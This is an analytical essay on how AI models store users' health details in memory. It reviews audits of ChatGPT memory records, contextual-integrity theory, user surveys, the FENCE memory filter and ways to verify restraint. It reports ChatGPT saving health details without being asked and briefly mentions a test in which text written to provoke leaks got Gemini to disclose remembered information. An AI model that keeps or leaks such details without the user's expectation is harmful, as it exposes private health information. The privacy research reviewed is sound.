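*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, 2026) analysed 179,057 ChatGPT conversations that 1,057 people in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan had donated in February 2026. The files from 766 of them also contained 7,051 records of what ChatGPT had saved to memory. The study used a language model, Llama 3.3, to label health information in the conversations and memory records. Two people checked 200 of the labels and judged 94% to be correct. The memory records come from the older list of saved notes, not from the profile that ChatGPT now builds in the background.

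Zaman and Hoque report that 41% of the memory records disclosed something about health, but that figure is misleading. Nearly two thirds of those records fell into a category for details such as age, gender or occupation. The same model also scored 82% of all records as posing no risk, a score meant for text without personal health data. If those scores are right, at most 18% of the records can contain such data.

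A stricter count includes only symptoms, stigmatised conditions, clinical identifiers such as patient numbers, and the names of hospitals or doctors. That leaves 515 records, or about 7%. Only about 327 of all the records followed a request such as "remember this". Even if all of those were among the 515, nearly 190 were saved without a request. ChatGPT therefore saved health details unprompted, unless the labels are much less accurate than the check suggests.

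Whether OpenAI's steering had any effect is a separate matter. If it worked, health details should be rarer in memory than in the conversations. These percentages follow from the counts that Zaman and Hoque give:

| Main type of health information | Share of conversations | Share of memory records |
|---|---|---|
| Symptoms and physical complaints | 3.4% | 1.8% |
| Stigmatised conditions, such as mental illness or HIV | 1.7% | 1.9% |
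| Named hospitals, clinics or doctors | 1.8% | 2.7% |

Symptoms were about half as common in memory records as in conversations, perhaps because minor symptoms are seldom worth saving. Stigmatised conditions, where restraint matters most, were no rarer in memory. Zaman and Hoque scored 3.6% of both conversations and memory records as high or extreme risk, which doesn't support their stronger conclusion that memory disproportionately keeps high-risk information. The comparison is rough because ChatGPT saves notes from only some conversations. If those are more personal than average, the steering may have removed more than the table suggests.

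The audit also found that memory can turn an episode into a lasting trait. ChatGPT had recorded that one user "experiences a persistent dry cough" and that another was undergoing treatment for opioid addiction. The researchers changed details in these examples to protect people. In the same way, a user who was recovering from an eating disorder in March could still be recorded as having one in September.

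### Contextual integrity

Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, information should flow as people would expect from the setting in which they shared it, so a true and harmless-looking note can still be a problem. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) lists the five features that define a flow: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of the transfer, such as confidentiality. Changing one feature can make an acceptable flow unacceptable. For example, a patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist, but not to the patient's employer.

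Zaman and Hoque argue that the assistant breaks a norm when it uses the March conversation in September, even though the sender and recipient are the same, because people who ask about a health problem expect the details to stay in that chat. Many do, but others want the assistant to keep a full record, so the recipe is a borderline case. The violation would be much clearer if the assistant mentioned the disorder in a job application it was writing for him.

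An assistant can pass on a user's information without showing this in its reply. OpenAI notes that ChatGPT may use remembered details, such as dietary preferences, to refine a web search. If the assistant searched for recipes suitable for someone with an eating disorder, it would give the search service a fact that the man had told only the assistant.

The theory protects people less once they get used to a practice, as does a legal test based on how an ordinary person would react. If everyone assumes that assistants never forget, permanent memory may no longer violate any norm. One reply is that a norm must also serve the purpose of the setting. For example, patients need to speak openly for treatment to work, whatever practices they have got used to.

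### Testing whether assistants keep contexts apart

Tran and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which ChatGPT disclosed private information in situations where people would not. That result is old, and Jarin and colleagues point out that recent tests of memory and contextual integrity have used purpose-built systems, which often lack the safeguards of commercial products.

In an email test, Gemini, a commercial assistant, had a leakage rate of 31.9%. The test was a proof of concept that used text written to provoke leaks, so it shows that Gemini's safeguards could fail under attack, but not how often an ordinary email would reveal something from memory.

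An assistant can also personalise too much without sharing what it knows with anyone else. An Axios reporter asked ChatGPT for a portrait based on what it remembered, and the picture included a wedding ring although the reporter was no longer married. When Willison asked it to put a pelican costume on a photo of a dog, ChatGPT added a sign reading "Half Moon Bay", a place Willison had mentioned before. These are anecdotes, so they don't show how common such errors are.

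A proper test would have to count both failures to use a stored fact when it matters and uses of it when it doesn't. Researchers could store the fact that a user has had an eating disorder, then make 100 requests where it should matter, such as planning meals during recovery, and 100 where it should not, such as writing a birthday poem. An assistant that ignored memory would fail every request in the first set and make no mistakes in the second, so a test that scored only discretion would give it a perfect score. Some requests, such as one for "a light dinner", are harder to classify, and people who have had eating disorders are better placed than a provider to decide which set they belong in.

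### What users want an assistant to forget

In *What should AI forget?*, Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026) collected 179 incidents in a survey of 146 Americans who had told an AI system something and later wanted it forgotten. They sorted the incidents into 15 categories. Some, such as moments of emotional vulnerability, go beyond the usual legal lists of sensitive data. The last 50 participants added no new category, so the list probably covers most of what such people would name. Because the survey included only people who had wanted something forgotten, it can't show how common that wish is.

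Xu and colleagues then built a memory filter called FENCE, which works as follows:

1. The user chooses categories that should stay out of memory.
2. The software checks each conversation for information in those categories.
3. If it finds any, it keeps that conversation out of memory, but the assistant can still use the information in the current chat.
4. The user can make an exception in a particular case.

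The filter would have let the man decide once to keep his health out of memory, instead of having to remember to open a temporary chat each time. He could then have got detailed advice in March without the assistant saving a note that it could use in September.

Fifteen people tried both FENCE and the usual method of deleting memories afterwards, in varying order. They described the FENCE filter as easier to use and more trustworthy, and they better understood what the system would remember. They liked setting a rule once instead of checking each memory. The sample was small, all of the participants had previously wanted an AI to forget something, and the researchers were testing their own design.

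The filter has to detect an eating disorder to keep it out of memory, and detecting it is a sensitive inference. The filter also excludes the whole conversation by default. If the man had mentioned a nut allergy in the same chat, that would not be stored either, and the recipe he gets in September might contain almonds.

### What makes sharing acceptable

Tran and colleagues tested which features of an information flow matter to people. They showed each of 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios in which ChatGPT conversations were shared with an outside organisation. The scenarios varied at random in seven respects, including who received the conversations, for what purpose, and whether the user had consented. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how appropriate the sharing was and how much it would concern them.

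| Change in the scenario | Appropriateness | Concern |
|---|---|---|
| Users heard nothing about the collection, instead of being asked for consent | 4.2 points lower | 2.4 points higher |
| Users heard about the collection, instead of being asked for consent | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| The conversations were not anonymised | 1.4 points lower | No significant difference |
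| Identifying details stayed in | 2.0 points lower | 2.3 points higher |

The recipient and the purpose made no significant difference. Sharing with an insurance company scored within half a point of sharing with a hospital, and advertising scored about the same as research on the risks of AI.

Consent, anonymisation and the removal of identifying details made sharing only slightly less objectionable. Even with all three, the estimated score for the study's reference scenario was about 41, below the neutral 50, so people still didn't find sharing appropriate on average.

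The recipient didn't matter, which is surprising under contextual integrity. Participants may object to any outside sharing, or they may have stopped noticing the recipient after reading many similar paragraphs. Elsewhere in the survey, they distinguished between uses. Their willingness to give a chatbot their chat history for more personal answers averaged 63 out of 100. It fell to 47 for using that history to improve product recommendations, and to 27 for using it to make their social media posts more popular. They were least willing to give a chatbot access to their email, at 17.

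The scenarios were about sharing chats with outsiders, so they don't show how people judge an assistant's own memory. They do give some support to both remedies, disclosure and restraint. Telling people about the collection did about as well as asking for consent, and removing identifying details, a form of restraint, helped separately.

### Restraint that outsiders can check

Users have little reason to believe a promise they can't test. The strongest evidence of restraint comes from a system that never sends the data to the provider. If the model runs on the man's own phone, he can disconnect the phone from the internet and still get a recipe. Researchers can also monitor the phone's traffic once it reconnects, as they did when looking for secret recordings. But a model small enough for a phone is usually less capable, and anyone who can unlock the phone may be able to read the chats.

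Zaman and Hoque suggest a mixed approach, in which a small model on the device checks each message before it leaves. The model could replace names and places with invented ones, or label the message "do not store". Unlike the label, the invented details protect the user even if the provider breaks its promises.

Encryption can protect stored memories if only the user holds the key. But a model needs readable text to write a reply, so the provider could still see the text during processing. Sealed processing areas, such as the one Meta describes for its Incognito Chat, are meant to prevent this. The user's device can check a cryptographic fingerprint of the software in the sealed area before sending anything. That check is informative only if independent experts can inspect that software.

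Audits can test providers that keep readable data. Jarin and colleagues gave their invented users unusual personal facts, so that a correct answer was unlikely to come from general knowledge. Their audit took about 3,800 sessions and 400 hours. An audit like this can prove that an assistant kept something, but it is much harder to prove that it didn't. If the assistant stores each fact with probability p, the chance that it stores none of n facts is

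(1 − p)ⁿ

If an assistant stored 3.5% of such facts, an audit of 83 would find none about 5% of the time. Finding none would therefore make storage rates above 3.5% unlikely, but the audit could easily miss a rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of 0.1% with the same confidence would take about 3,000 facts. The calculation assumes that the facts are independent and that auditors find everything the assistant has stored, but in practice different styles of question brought out different facts.

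Some of this evidence is becoming harder to get. Zaman and Hoque relied on memory entries in the files that ChatGPT users can download. As far as they could tell, these files no longer included such entries by September 2026. To see the entries, auditors would need OpenAI to give them direct access to its memory systems, either voluntarily or because a regulator required it.

### Costs, and restraint that nobody notices

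Forgetting can be dangerous. Some blood-pressure drugs raise potassium levels, so the woman with the tablets could come to harm if an assistant forgot about them and recommended a potassium-based salt substitute. Stored lab results also helped the traveller to whom ChatGPT suggested a fifth vaccination, although she leads personalisation at OpenAI and so isn't a neutral witness. Limits on storage could also keep an assistant from noticing a pattern of threats that emerges only over several chats, which is one argument for OpenAI's safety exception applying even when memory is off.

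Restraint may also fail to make users feel freer. The man who receives an ordinary recipe can't tell whether the assistant has forgotten his disorder, is ignoring it or is quietly adjusting the meal. If he suspects it is adjusting the meal, he may avoid asking about food even though the provider deleted the note months ago. Such suspicion seems common, since Tran and colleagues' participants rated their belief that their chats would stay private at an average of only 40 out of 100. Xu and colleagues cite a study in which people thought less of a chatbot with memory when they couldn't see what it remembered, and more of it when they could.

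If the assistant told the user in September, "I haven't saved what you told me about your eating disorder", it would bring up exactly what he wanted to leave behind. It would be better to tell him in March, when he first mentions it. Zaman and Hoque propose a small notice beside a message whenever the assistant saves a health detail, with buttons to undo or edit. The same space could show "Not saved to memory", with a link to a page stating how long the provider keeps the log. He would learn about the limit while he was already discussing the subject, and could still decide how much more to write.
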